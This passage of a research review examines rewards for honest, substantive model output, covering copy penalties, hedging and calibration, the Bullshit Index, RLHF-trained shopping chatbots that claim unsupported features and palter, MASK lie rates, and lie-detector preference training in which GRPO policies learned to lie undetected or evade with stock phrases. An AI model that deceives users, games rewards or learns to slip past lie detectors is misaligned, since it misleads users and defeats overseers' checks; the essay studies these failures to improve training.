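| Faithfulness, KL penalty | 27% | 32% | 23% | 83 | 2.0 |
| Faithfulness, copy penalty | 6% | 82% | 80% | 29 | 1.2 |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 22% | 13% | 0.2% | 109 | 3.0 |

The KL penalty stopped the rise in copying, but refusals became more than four times as common. The copy penalty nearly eliminated copying, but the model then refused most questions. Refusing avoids the copy penalty because a refusal contains no copied text. The faithfulness reward on ASQA also stayed high, at 92 per cent, even though the model refused 65 per cent of the questions, so the checker evidently accepted many refusals as supported.

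Pham and colleagues propose Authored-Sentence Credit, the last row of the table. It gives a sentence credit only if the sentence is not mostly copied, the checker does not accept it from the question alone, and the passages support it. The credit rises with the checker's probability that the passages support the sentence. A probability of 0.6 gives a credit of 0.26, and 0.9 gives 0.85.

The method also compares each sentence with all the sentences in the group of answers. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence the advantage of its whole answer, so in the base models' samples it would have reinforced 72 per cent of the copied sentences whose probability it changed, and 76 per cent of the well-supported original ones. The new method gives a copied, vacuous or unsupported sentence the lowest possible advantage, even if the rest of the answer is excellent.

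The vacuity test is one of the few scores for emptiness itself that researchers have used to train a model, though it is a narrow one. Removing it raised the share of the model's sentences that were vacuous from 13 to 19 per cent, and the error rate on a set of experts' questions from 3.7 to 7.5 per cent.

Across four models and five sets of questions, the full method lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by 38 per cent at the median and raised the number of supported ones by 46 per cent. Human annotators who checked one model also found an improvement, with unsupported sentences falling from 33 per cent before training to 25 per cent after. Two LLM judges rated the trained models' answers about as good overall as the original models' answers.

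The extra sentences may have told readers little that they wanted to know. None of the tests checks whether a sentence answers the question, so a supported remark about a side issue earns full credit. The models' coverage of the reference answers' content rose only from 45.0 to 46.8 per cent. The copy test also misses close paraphrases because it compares exact wording, although the trained models usually wrote fewer near-copies than the original models did.

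The method also makes models answer when they shouldn't, because it doesn't reward declining. The trained models refused less often even when the passages did not contain the answer, and on those questions the judge preferred the original models' refusals.

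## Telling honest uncertainty from evasive hedging

A model that lacks the evidence for an answer can decline to give one or give a qualified one. Whether the qualification is honest depends on the information the model has, which readers can't determine from the wording.

### The same words with different evidence

In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a television with HDR, a feature that improves contrast. The chatbot's product table doesn't specify HDR for any of its three sets. Before RLHF, the model replied that it had no information on HDR, recommended one set but added "I'm not certain if it has HDR capability", and told the customer to check the specifications. After RLHF, it said that two of the sets were "likely" to have HDR and "might" meet the requirement.

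Both replies hedge. In the first, the chatbot tells the customer what it doesn't know, although its choice of set is still a guess. In the second, "likely" implies evidence that the chatbot doesn't have. A detector that looked only for qualifiers would flag both replies but pass the flat statement that two sets have HDR, which is worse than either. A scorer needs the product table to tell the replies apart.

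### Weasel words in political answers

Liang and colleagues' judge found weasel words in 36 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to political opinion prompts and in 83 per cent of GPT-4o-mini's. On bad-faith prompts about conspiracy theories, the rate was 69 per cent for Qwen-2.5-72b and 91 per cent for GPT-4o-mini. Liang and colleagues suggest that the models use ambiguous language strategically, to avoid committing themselves on controversial claims. But they didn't count how many of the qualifiers were warranted, so the hedging could be mostly evasive or mostly accurate.

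The judge's instructions make it hard to tell whether a flagged qualifier is honest or evasive. They list words like "might" and "some", passive constructions, and unnamed authorities, as in "experts believe". "Some experts doubt that the Moon landings were faked" is evasive because the evidence supports a much firmer statement, but "Some people believe that the landings were faked" uses the same qualifier and is accurate. On whether taxes should rise, "many economists argue" may describe a real split in the profession or may avoid the question. Somebody would have to check each qualifier in the answers to see whether the evidence supports a firmer claim. The flags themselves are also doubtful, because human raters hardly agreed on weasel words when they judged other replies.

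*Jagged Judges* (2026), a test of how easily judges change their verdicts, includes a scale that ranks political answers from most direct to most hedging. These answers have no ground truth, so nobody can tell whether a judge that changed its verdict corrected a mistake or made one. A score on such a scale measures how much an answer hedges but doesn't show whether the hedging was justified.

### Hedges on questions with known answers

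Factual questions make it possible to estimate how many hedges are warranted, because the answers can be checked. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions and recorded whether each answer contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and unhedged ones 40.2 per cent. If a hedge is warranted whenever the answer is wrong, nearly two-thirds of the hedges were warranted. The true share is probably higher, because some of the correct hedged answers may have been lucky guesses, which also warrant a hedge.

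Missing hedges were a much bigger problem than needless ones. Of the wrong answers, 75.3 per cent had no hedge, and by these figures the unhedged wrong answers outnumbered the hedged right ones by about five to one. Hedging was also a weak signal of error, with an AUROC of only 0.56. A penalty on hedges would therefore have fallen mainly on answers that needed them and missed most of the wrong answers.

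Sadi and colleagues also asked each question with a key detail removed. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined 33.7 per cent of the time, and 52.0 per cent of the answers they did give were wrong. Only 27 of the 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. Wrong answers to these questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to the complete ones (27.3 and 22.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance).

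The models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and were told to be concise, so they may ask questions and hedge more in ordinary use. The coding of hedges was also less clear-cut than the final kappa suggests. The raters' first attempt gave 0.50, and they reached 1.0 by rereading the definitions and scoring the answers again.

### Judges and reward models that penalise uncertainty

Models may hedge too little partly because training has discouraged it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an open reward model on questions about capital cities, using opening phrases such as "I think it's" as the replies. Plain phrases had a mean reward of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged phrases implies a 99.7 per cent chance that an annotator would prefer the plain one.

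The annotators' preference against hedges was far weaker. In the data used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of the chosen texts and 5.02 per cent of the rejected ones. As with length, the reward model seems to have exaggerated a slight preference, though it may also have given some phrases low scores because they rarely appeared on their own in the training data.

Removing a hedge makes a statement sound confident. In the same study, 25 people saw the start of a reply to a hard trivia question and decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90 per cent of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, but when they saw a hedge they looked up the answer about 90 per cent of the time. Misplaced confidence also had lasting effects. Other participants played 50 rounds with feedback, and in five of the first 20 the assistant sounded sure of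 a wrong answer. In the later rounds, when the wording was reliable again, their accuracy was 86 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for a group that had instead seen five needless hedges.

LLM judges of that period had a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark in which a judge compares an answer with a reference and decides only whether it is correct, so hedges should make no difference. GPT-4o accepted 92.7 per cent of one model's correct answers when they were plain and 73.7 per cent when they had hedges. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent, while GPT-4-turbo's rose slightly, from 86.5 to 88.5. People's accuracy hardly changed (87.3 and 87.0 per cent).

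The EMBER researchers also added hedges to a stronger model's answers and compared them with a weaker model's. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the stronger model's win rate fell from 58.6 to 22.8 per cent. That result is harder to interpret because the researchers added the hedges whether or not the model was unsure, and "I'm not sure, but" does make an answer worse if the writer knows the answer is right.

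Newer reward models are still biased against hedging. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to multiple-choice questions. When only the correct answer had this opening, the five reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The four newer models lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points. DeBERTa, which had penalised hedged phrases heavily in the capital-city test, lost only 9.4 points because it was already close to guessing on these questions and had little accuracy to lose.

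A reward model should score a hedged wrong answer higher than a confident wrong one. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models did so in only 0.7 to 5.6 per cent of cases. Training on their scores would therefore make a policy more confident in its mistakes.

### When declining pays

A developer can avoid judging the wording by rewarding the decision to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns a, a wrong one loses w and declining earns d. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns pa − (1 − p)w on average, which is more than d when

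p > (d + w) / (a + w)

If a correct answer scores 1 point and anything else scores 0, the threshold is zero, so even a wild guess is worth making. KnowRL, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, gives +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining. The threshold is then (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or 2/3. A model with a 60 per cent chance of being right should therefore decline, because answering scores 0.8 on average and declining scores 1.

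On hard questions, a model scores better under this reward if it never answers. Before any training, Amatya and colleagues' Llama model got 3.4 per cent of SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, right and declined 81.2 per cent. It would average 0.73 points per question under KnowRL's scheme, compared with 1 for declining every question. After FactGRPO training, which gives no credit for declining, the model declined only 41.4 per cent. It got 5.2 per cent right and 53.4 per cent wrong, which would average −0.02 under KnowRL's scheme.

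Several of the KnowRL reproductions collapsed into refusals, including every run that used the published code's learning rate and every run that skipped an initial stage of supervised training. A run with that stage and a different learning rate did not collapse, and its refusal rate was 0.2 per cent near the end of training.

GRPO may make such a collapse hard to reverse, because a group in which every response declines to answer provides no training signal in favor of answering. The policy has to produce an occasional answer before training can reinforce answering.

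Refusals can also raise a score without any gain in knowledge. The checkpoint that KnowRL's developers released declines most SimpleQA questions, and Amatya and colleagues found that its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 per cent on a metric that excludes refusals. A model that answered 1,000 questions and got 20 right would show the same rise if it declined 650 of the questions it had got wrong. When Amatya and colleagues trained their Llama model with KnowRL, it declined about as often as before (82.2 per cent) and was no more accurate on the questions it attempted.

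### Rewarding a stated probability

A threshold only separates answering from declining, so the reader can't tell a 70 per cent chance from near certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with its confidence, q, and used the reward

r = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is

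p(1 − (1 − q)²) − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

A model's average score is highest only when the confidence it reports, q, equals p, its chance of being right. If that chance is 60 per cent, the model scores 0.36 on average by reporting 0.6, and 0.20 by reporting either 1.0 or 0.2. An honest report scores p² on average, which rises with p, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be correct.

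Both parts of the reward matter. With the penalty −(q − c)² alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. The first term removes that advantage, but it would not do so with the logarithmic penalty that forecasters often use. With natural logarithms, an honest answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence would earn 0.

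Damani and colleagues used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed to answer. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, calculated over groups of answers with similar confidence. The other tests are six sets of questions the model had not trained on.

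| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

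The combined reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidence was still off by 21 points on average. It sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

A model can also have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A model that was right 62.1 per cent of the time and always reported 62.1 per cent confidence would have a calibration error of zero. Its mean squared error, the average of (q − c)², would be 0.235. The trained model's mean squared error was 0.21, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.69. It had learned to distinguish them to some extent, but much of the improvement came from lowering its confidence overall.

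### Why long answers are harder

These experiments used short answers that a program could mark right or wrong. A long answer contains many claims with different chances of being true, and it expresses confidence in words such as "probably", which have to be converted into numbers before a reward can be calculated. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), several language models estimate how confident an answer sounds, on a scale from 0 to 100, from its wording alone. Those answers are at most one sentence long. In a paragraph, a single "probably" may apply to one claim or to all of them. According to *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Eikema and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can improve a model's hedges.

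The checker adds its own errors. Where Amatya and colleagues' two human annotators agreed with each other, the automatic checker was right about 97 per cent of the claims it accepted but only 65 per cent of those it rejected. Suppose a checker rejects a fifth of true claims and accepts no false ones. A claim with a 90 per cent chance of being true then passes 72 per cent of the time, and the reward is highest if the model reports 72 per cent. Training would teach the model to hedge claims it has good reason to make firmly. In a shared task described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), needless hedges cut acceptance of correct turns from 87 to 49 per cent.

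Even with a perfect checker, the policy could still choose which claims to make. Under Damani and colleagues' formula, a claim with probability p of being true scores p² on average if it is honestly qualified. If a developer adds up the scores for all the claims in an answer, every extra claim raises the total, and safe generalities raise it most. If the developer averages them instead, an answer with one claim that is 95 per cent likely to be true scores 0.90. Adding an honestly hedged claim that is 60 per cent likely to be true lowers the score to 0.63. The policy would learn to leave out the second claim, even if it was the one the reader had asked about.

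## Scoring sincerity by comparing what a model says with what it believes

Damani and colleagues' reward works only where somebody knows the right answer. A sincerity score doesn't need the right answer, because it compares what a model asserts with what the model treats as likely. It therefore doesn't penalize honest mistakes. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so researchers have to measure something else in their place.

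### The Bullshit Index

Liang and colleagues measure a model's indifference to truth over a set of statements. For each statement they record a belief and a claim. The belief, p, is the probability the model gives to "yes" when the researchers ask it separately whether the statement is true. The claim, y, is 1 if the model tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it tells the user that it is false. The Bullshit Index is

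BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between beliefs and claims:

r = [(mean p where y = 1) − (mean p where y = 0)] / σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the beliefs and q is the share of claims that are "true".

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, so that σ is 0.354. If it calls the first two true and the others false, the mean beliefs are 0.85 and 0.15, and r is 0.70/0.354 × 0.5, or 0.99. Other patterns of claims give other results:

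| Claims | r | Index |
|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, false | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| True, false, false, true | 0 | 1 |
| False, false, true, true | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, true, true, true | Undefined | Undefined |

The consistent liar in the fourth row scores as well as the honest speaker in the first. This follows Frankfurt's view that a liar has to keep track of the truth, but it means that a low index doesn't prove honesty. Liang and colleagues therefore also look at the sign of r.

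The index can't score the salesman in the last row, who says yes to everything, because there are no "false" claims to compare with the "true" ones. Yet he is one of the clearest cases of indifference.

The model in the second row affirms every statement it considers at least 20 per cent likely and denies the rest, so its claims follow its beliefs perfectly, but with a low threshold. It scores 0.35 because it overclaims, not because it answers at random. An overly cautious model that affirmed only the first statement would also score 0.35.

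The index also doesn't measure how firmly a model speaks. If a model's beliefs are 0.7, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and it states the first two as certainly true and the others as certainly false, the index is zero, its best score. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) describes a model like this, whose internal confidence is exactly right but which answers every question with a flat assertion. Users who trust the answers it is 70 per cent confident in will be wrong 30 per cent of the time.

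The index is a poor detector of vacuous text. Text that claims nothing, such as "This red car captivates everyone", has no value for y and is left out of the calculation, and a sincere platitude scores well.

In the shopping test described below, the belief question allows only "yes" or "no", even when the model's information doesn't settle the answer, so some recorded beliefs are forced guesses. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that such probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty.

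They take the index values for two OpenAI models, 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, as a sign of substantial indifference. That test used only scenarios in which the prompt had told the model about a fault, such as a fund's high risk, and y recorded whether the model disclosed it. A model that has just read that a fund is risky should believe it every time, and if its beliefs hardly vary, the correlation will be near zero however candid the model is. The published correlations are also about ten times too large for the index values beside them (−0.48 next to 0.952, where the formula requires 0.048), probably because of an error in the table.

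### A chatbot trained to please shoppers

The stronger evidence comes from a simulated shop called Marketplace. A customer who needs one particular feature chooses among three products. The customer can see only the prices, while the chatbot has a table of eight features for each product. Liang and colleagues made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios, for 3,600 in total, by listing the needed feature as present, unspecified or absent for the cheapest product. They compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction.

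| Entry in the chatbot's table | Chatbot claimed the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

An older model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way. Its index rose by 0.285 on the original scenarios (95% interval: 0.216 to 0.355).

Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them. Their belief data support this, because after training the model claimed features far more often even when it gave them a low probability. But the trained model still claimed a feature more often when it was present than when it was absent, so some of the rise in the index probably reflects a lower threshold for saying yes, as in the second row of the earlier table.

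More than 80 per cent of the trained model's replies got the top satisfaction rating, but all four forms of misleading output also became more common. Liang and colleagues give the increases below as percentages without saying whether they are percentage points or relative changes. The last two columns show how much each form changed the value of the customer's purchase.

| Form | Increase, shopping | Increase, other assistant roles | Increase, political prompts | Effect on purchase, before RLHF | Effect on purchase, after RLHF |
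|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% | +0.11 | +0.08 |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% | −0.15 | +0.04 |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% | −0.58 | −0.53 |

A purchase has a value of −1 if the product lacks the required feature, and buying nothing has a value of 0. The value of buying a suitable product is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In the vacuum-cleaner example, the $302 machine with the filter has a value of 1 and the $363 one has a value of 0.83. Each effect is a regression coefficient, the expected change when a reply contains that form and the other three stay the same.

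After training, paltering left customers 0.89 worse off, which is most of the difference between the best purchase and no purchase. Empty rhetoric did no measurable harm, though this measure leaves out its most obvious harm, wasting the reader's time. The regression also can't fully separate the effect of paltering from the effect of the situations in which it occurs. A chatbot has something to leave out mainly when the product has a defect, and then the purchase is likely to go badly anyway, whereas empty praise can accompany any product. Even so, a reward that removed only empty rhetoric would have done little to help these customers.

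The models were small and trained on a single kind of task, and the increases were much smaller outside the shop. Larger models could show similar increases without further training. GPT-4o-mini's unverified claims rose by 26.1 per cent when the prompt made it serve both the user and a company with conflicting interests. When it reasoned before answering, its empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 per cent and its paltering by 11.5 per cent.

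### Feedback after the outcome is known

The same group had already proposed a remedy in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a rating given at the end of a conversation is a forecast, which the chatbot can influence. Suppose a shopper values a machine with a HEPA filter at 1 and one without at −1. If the chatbot's wording persuades her that there is a 90 per cent chance a machine has the filter, she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and rates the chat highly. If the machine has no filter, the purchase is worth −1, but her rating has already rewarded the chatbot's answer.

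Their method delays the rating until a simulated customer has read the advice, decided what to buy and learned whether the product has the required feature. The customer then says which of two conversations was better. The chatbot's words can still affect what the customer buys, but not what the customer finds out afterwards. A large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer during training, so no real shopper had to make a bad purchase.

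Two hundred people then tried the results. Each dealt with one of two versions of Llama-3-8b in one of ten scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Straight after the chat, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. But the advice from the one trained on immediate ratings scored below 0, the value of leaving the shop without buying anything, so it was worse than no advice. Ten scenarios with prewritten replies are a narrow test, but the difference is large. Training with hindsight also helped a little on other tasks. On a set of hallucination tests, the average score was 0.44 for the original model, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after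 training with hindsight.

Hindsight feedback rewards good outcomes regardless of what the model believes, so a chatbot that made a lucky guess would get the same reward as one that reported what it knew. It also needs an outcome that somebody can simulate. A missing filter is easy to reveal, but there is no comparable point at which the reader of an essay on leadership learns whether it was useful. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex situations with long-term effects would need other kinds of simulation.

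### Catching a lie in a single statement

The Bullshit Index measures a model across many statements, but training requires a score for each answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says with what it believes one example at a time. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact. One prompt pressures the model to misstate the fact, for instance by requesting a press statement that the truth would undermine. Other prompts ask about the fact neutrally, three times, and for yes-or-no facts two more questions ask about it indirectly.

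If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief; otherwise, the model has no belief on that point. An LLM judge extracts the position taken in each reply, and a program compares them. A statement that contradicts the belief is a lie, while a phrase like "some people say" counts as evasion because it takes no position. The final verdicts matched the researchers' labels on 86.4 per cent of 150 hand-labelled examples.

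The consistent liar who gets a near-perfect Bullshit Index would fail every item on this test. Among well-known models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0 per cent for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate about facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but, if anything, less honest (−0.60). These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

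If the score were used as a reward, a policy could get full marks by never committing itself, because the headline measure is one minus the share of lies and evasion doesn't count as a lie. No model was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet must have evaded or shown no belief in at least 27 per cent. The benchmark also leaves out lies of omission by design, so it would miss paltering, the form of deception that did the most damage in the shop.

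### Lie detectors in preference training

Another approach is to look for signs of deception inside a model. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each with background facts, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive one. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an app whether anything unusual has happened, and the deceptive reply hides that the app had recommended unsuitable content to children.

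The detector is a simple classifier that reads the numbers in a language model's middle layer after the model has processed a reply. The researchers trained it on 5 per cent of the examples, for which they assumed they had expensive, reliable labels. For the rest, they simulated cheap annotators who like a convincing lie, but if the detector flags a reply, an expert checks it. They assigned a reward of 2 to a lie the detector missed, 1 to the truth and −1 to a lie it caught. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a missed lie beats the truth 73 per cent of the time and a caught one 12 per cent. The detector affected training only through these labels.

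If the detector catches a share t of lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than the truth earns whenever t is above one third. With a detector that catches 70 per cent of lies, the average lie earns −0.1, so a policy should be honest unless it can tell which lies the detector will miss, in which case it would still do best by lying.

The results depended on whether the training method let the policy learn which lies the detector missed, as GRPO does by scoring the policy's own replies. When the detector caught less than about 70 to 75 per cent of lies, GRPO produced policies that deceived users in over 85 per cent of replies, nearly always undetected. The policy lied in 93 per cent of replies in a run where the detector caught 57 per cent of lies, and in 8 per cent in a run where it caught 95 per cent. DPO trains only on fixed pairs of replies, and its policies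 lied in under 25 per cent of replies at realistic detection rates. In one DPO run where the detector caught 82 per cent of lies, the policy lied in 15 per cent of replies.

With a detector that caught about 70 per cent of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave strengthened the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and rose to about 90 per cent when they made the penalty weak. A strong penalty protects against deception only if the starting model is already fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 90 per cent of lies, the penalty made much less difference, apparently because the reward model's training data contained too few missed lies for it to learn to score them highly. Consistent with that explanation, more powerful reward models generally led to more deception. High detection rates may therefore protect less well as reward models improve.

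When the penalty was almost absent, the replies all followed a single template, with a stock expression of caution and then a vague mention of the topic. At the normal setting, they were varied and fluent. Pressure to appear truthful had thus produced evasive hedging, which would be easier to notice across many replies than in one.

### From one billion to 405 billion parameters

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure on five Llama models and six Qwen models, using a method related to GRPO. The researchers kept each model's distance from its starting version roughly constant, so that this distance would not confound comparisons between model sizes. With a detector that caught 99 per cent of lies, undetected deception occurred in 34 per cent of replies from the smallest Llama model and 14 per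 cent from the largest.

Better detection only partly explains this result. At lower detection rates, the larger reward models were better at identifying the lies that earned reward. The larger models also deceived less before reinforcement learning began, and the limit on how far training could move them kept them close to that starting point. The researchers ran few experiments at the largest size, and their judge of deception, GPT-4o, agreed with people 86 per cent of the time, so the downward trend is more trustworthy than the exact figure of 14 per cent.

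The main practical problem was false alarms, because an expert would have to check every truthful reply that the detector flagged. When the detector's training data matched the task, it flagged fewer than 3 per cent of truthful replies at a 90 per cent detection rate, except with the smallest models. A detector trained on examples from the MASK benchmark flagged over 30 per cent of truthful replies by Qwen models. At high detection rates, a detector trained on other models' replies flagged more than half of the truthful replies that an eight-billion-parameter Llama model had written itself.

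A cheaper variant skips the experts and gives every flagged reply −1, true or not. It did about as well as the original, with 10 to 20 per cent undetected deception at detection rates of 90 per cent or more. It still worked when the false alarm rate reached about 50 per cent, because the labels, though noisy, still favoured honesty. If the detector flags nearly every lie and half of the truthful replies, the truthful reply is preferred in 88 per cent of comparisons when it isn't flagged and 50 per cent when it is, or 69 per cent overall.

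Some policies again picked up stock phrases. Nearly every reply by the smallest Qwen model opened with "Unfortunately" and announced a disclosure, and many of these replies were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a style that earned a high reward regardless of content. The Llama models had a milder version of the habit, mostly opening with "Certainly" and ending with an offer of more information.

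Both studies simulated the annotators, and every comparison paired a lie with a truthful reply. Neither study measured how useful the replies were. A vague reply that contradicts nothing could therefore pass as harmless, and in the 2026 study the judge labelled replies that didn't answer the question "ambiguous" rather than deceptive. Every deception could also be checked against the conversation, which is the easiest case for a human reviewer with enough time.

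### Whether a model has beliefs to be insincere about

All of these measures assume that a model has something like a belief. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu dispute this in Undark's *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (2023), though more mildly than Liang and colleagues' summary suggests. They write that a language model has no beliefs "in the conventional sense". They think it can still produce bullshit because the necessary intent can belong to its designers, who built it to impress people without taking care that its output was true.

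Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues that ChatGPT and similar systems "cannot care" about truth, which makes them bullshit machines in Frankfurt's technical sense. Liang and colleagues cite a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which misleads people about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth and so could come from something with no motives.

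Pantsar and Fabry (2024) argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that chatbots don't hallucinate, confabulate or bullshit, and that metaphors from human psychology don't improve our understanding of their factual errors.

Ren and colleagues think it reasonable to say that a model believes something if the same information guides its answers to many different questions, whether or not the belief resembles a human one. For example, a model that names Paris as the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when someone asks how to get from the south of France to the capital.

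The Marketplace results are hard to reconcile with the claim that models are simply indifferent to the truth. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between the chatbot's claims and its product table fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 afterwards. If indifference were built into every language model to the same degree, training should not have changed it. A critic can reply that a thermometer also tracks the temperature without caring about it, and that a broken thermometer hasn't become insincere. That is a fair objection to the word "sincerity", but a shopper still has good reason to prefer the chatbot as it was before RLHF.

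A more damaging objection would be that the measured beliefs are unstable. If a model's answer to the belief question changes with the wording, a gap between belief and claim shows only that two prompts got different answers. Ren and colleagues check for this in MASK by asking several times and allowing for "no belief". Liang and colleagues' shopping test relies on one forced choice, so its index values rest on weaker evidence of belief than MASK's lie rates. The rise in false claims doesn't depend on measured beliefs, because the claims can be checked against the product table.

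DeVilling avoids the question by attributing the indifference to the reward. If developers reward satisfaction and not accuracy, the output will be indifferent to truth even if the model has no mental states, which he calls "bullshit without bullshitter". He overstates the case when he writes that truth has no influence on such rewards, because annotators catch some errors. But researchers can test his account without settling what a belief is. If he is right, changing what developers reward should change how closely the output follows the facts. The hindsight experiment is some evidence for this, since the two chatbots shared a base model and differed in when the customer gave the rating.

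## Training models with rewards for substantive writing

Developers can try to make a model's writing more substantive by rewarding substance directly. Researchers first tried this on chatbots that answered almost everything with some version of "I don't know".

### Early penalties for dull replies

Chatbots that learned from film subtitles gave such replies because they are common in the data and fit nearly any remark. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained one with a reward that combined three scores:

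r = 0.25r₁ + 0.25r₂ + 0.5r₃

The score r₁ falls when a reply is likely to get one of eight listed dull responses, such as "I have no idea". The score r₂ falls when a speaker's turn resembles the same speaker's previous turn. The score r₃ rewards relevant replies by combining the probability of the reply given the conversation with the probability of the previous remark given the reply. The second probability is low for "I don't know" because it could follow almost any remark.

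In training, two copies of the model talked to each other for up to five turns. Human judges then compared the trained model with an older one trained only on a relevance score like r₃. They preferred the new model in 72 per cent of five-turn conversations and the older one in 12 per cent. For single replies, the figures were 40 and 36 per cent, so the new model's advantage was mostly in keeping a conversation going.

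Some of the new model's replies raised the reward without adding information. When asked for its full name, the older model replied "I have no idea", and the new one replied "What's yours?" Questions are easy to answer, so they score well on r₁, and the new model tended to end its turns with one. The repetition penalty compared only consecutive turns, so two copies could still keep asking each other's name and age. The model also sometimes changed to a less relevant topic. Li and colleagues concluded that a handwritten reward can't cover everything that makes a good conversation.

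Google's *LaMDA* (2022) used human raters, who marked whether each reply made sense, was specific and was interesting. Rating sense alone was not enough, because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70 per cent on it, more than some large dialogue models. LaMDA learned to predict the ratings and used its predictions to rank candidate replies, giving sense three times the weight of specificity or interest. This is a form of best-of-n selection, so it can reject a dull reply only if the model has also produced a better one.

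### Judges that preferred the model's version

Current models can produce plenty of content, but it is harder to find a judge that can tell whether that content was worth writing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Meta, tested judges on computer-science papers. The researchers removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a paper and had a model write the missing section from the rest, at about the original length. A judge then compared the new section with the original.

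GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. When the judge chose the better of the two sections, it preferred the model's version in 63.5 to 84.6 per cent of cases, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When it scored both sections against a rubric generated for that paper, the model's version scored higher every time.

These verdicts are mistakes only if the originals were better. Li and colleagues assumed they were, and don't report a blind comparison in which people chose between the originals and the models' versions. "Expert" is also a weak label for the papers used to develop and test the rubrics, because the researchers had Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, rate the writing in 400 papers and kept the 13 with the highest ratings.

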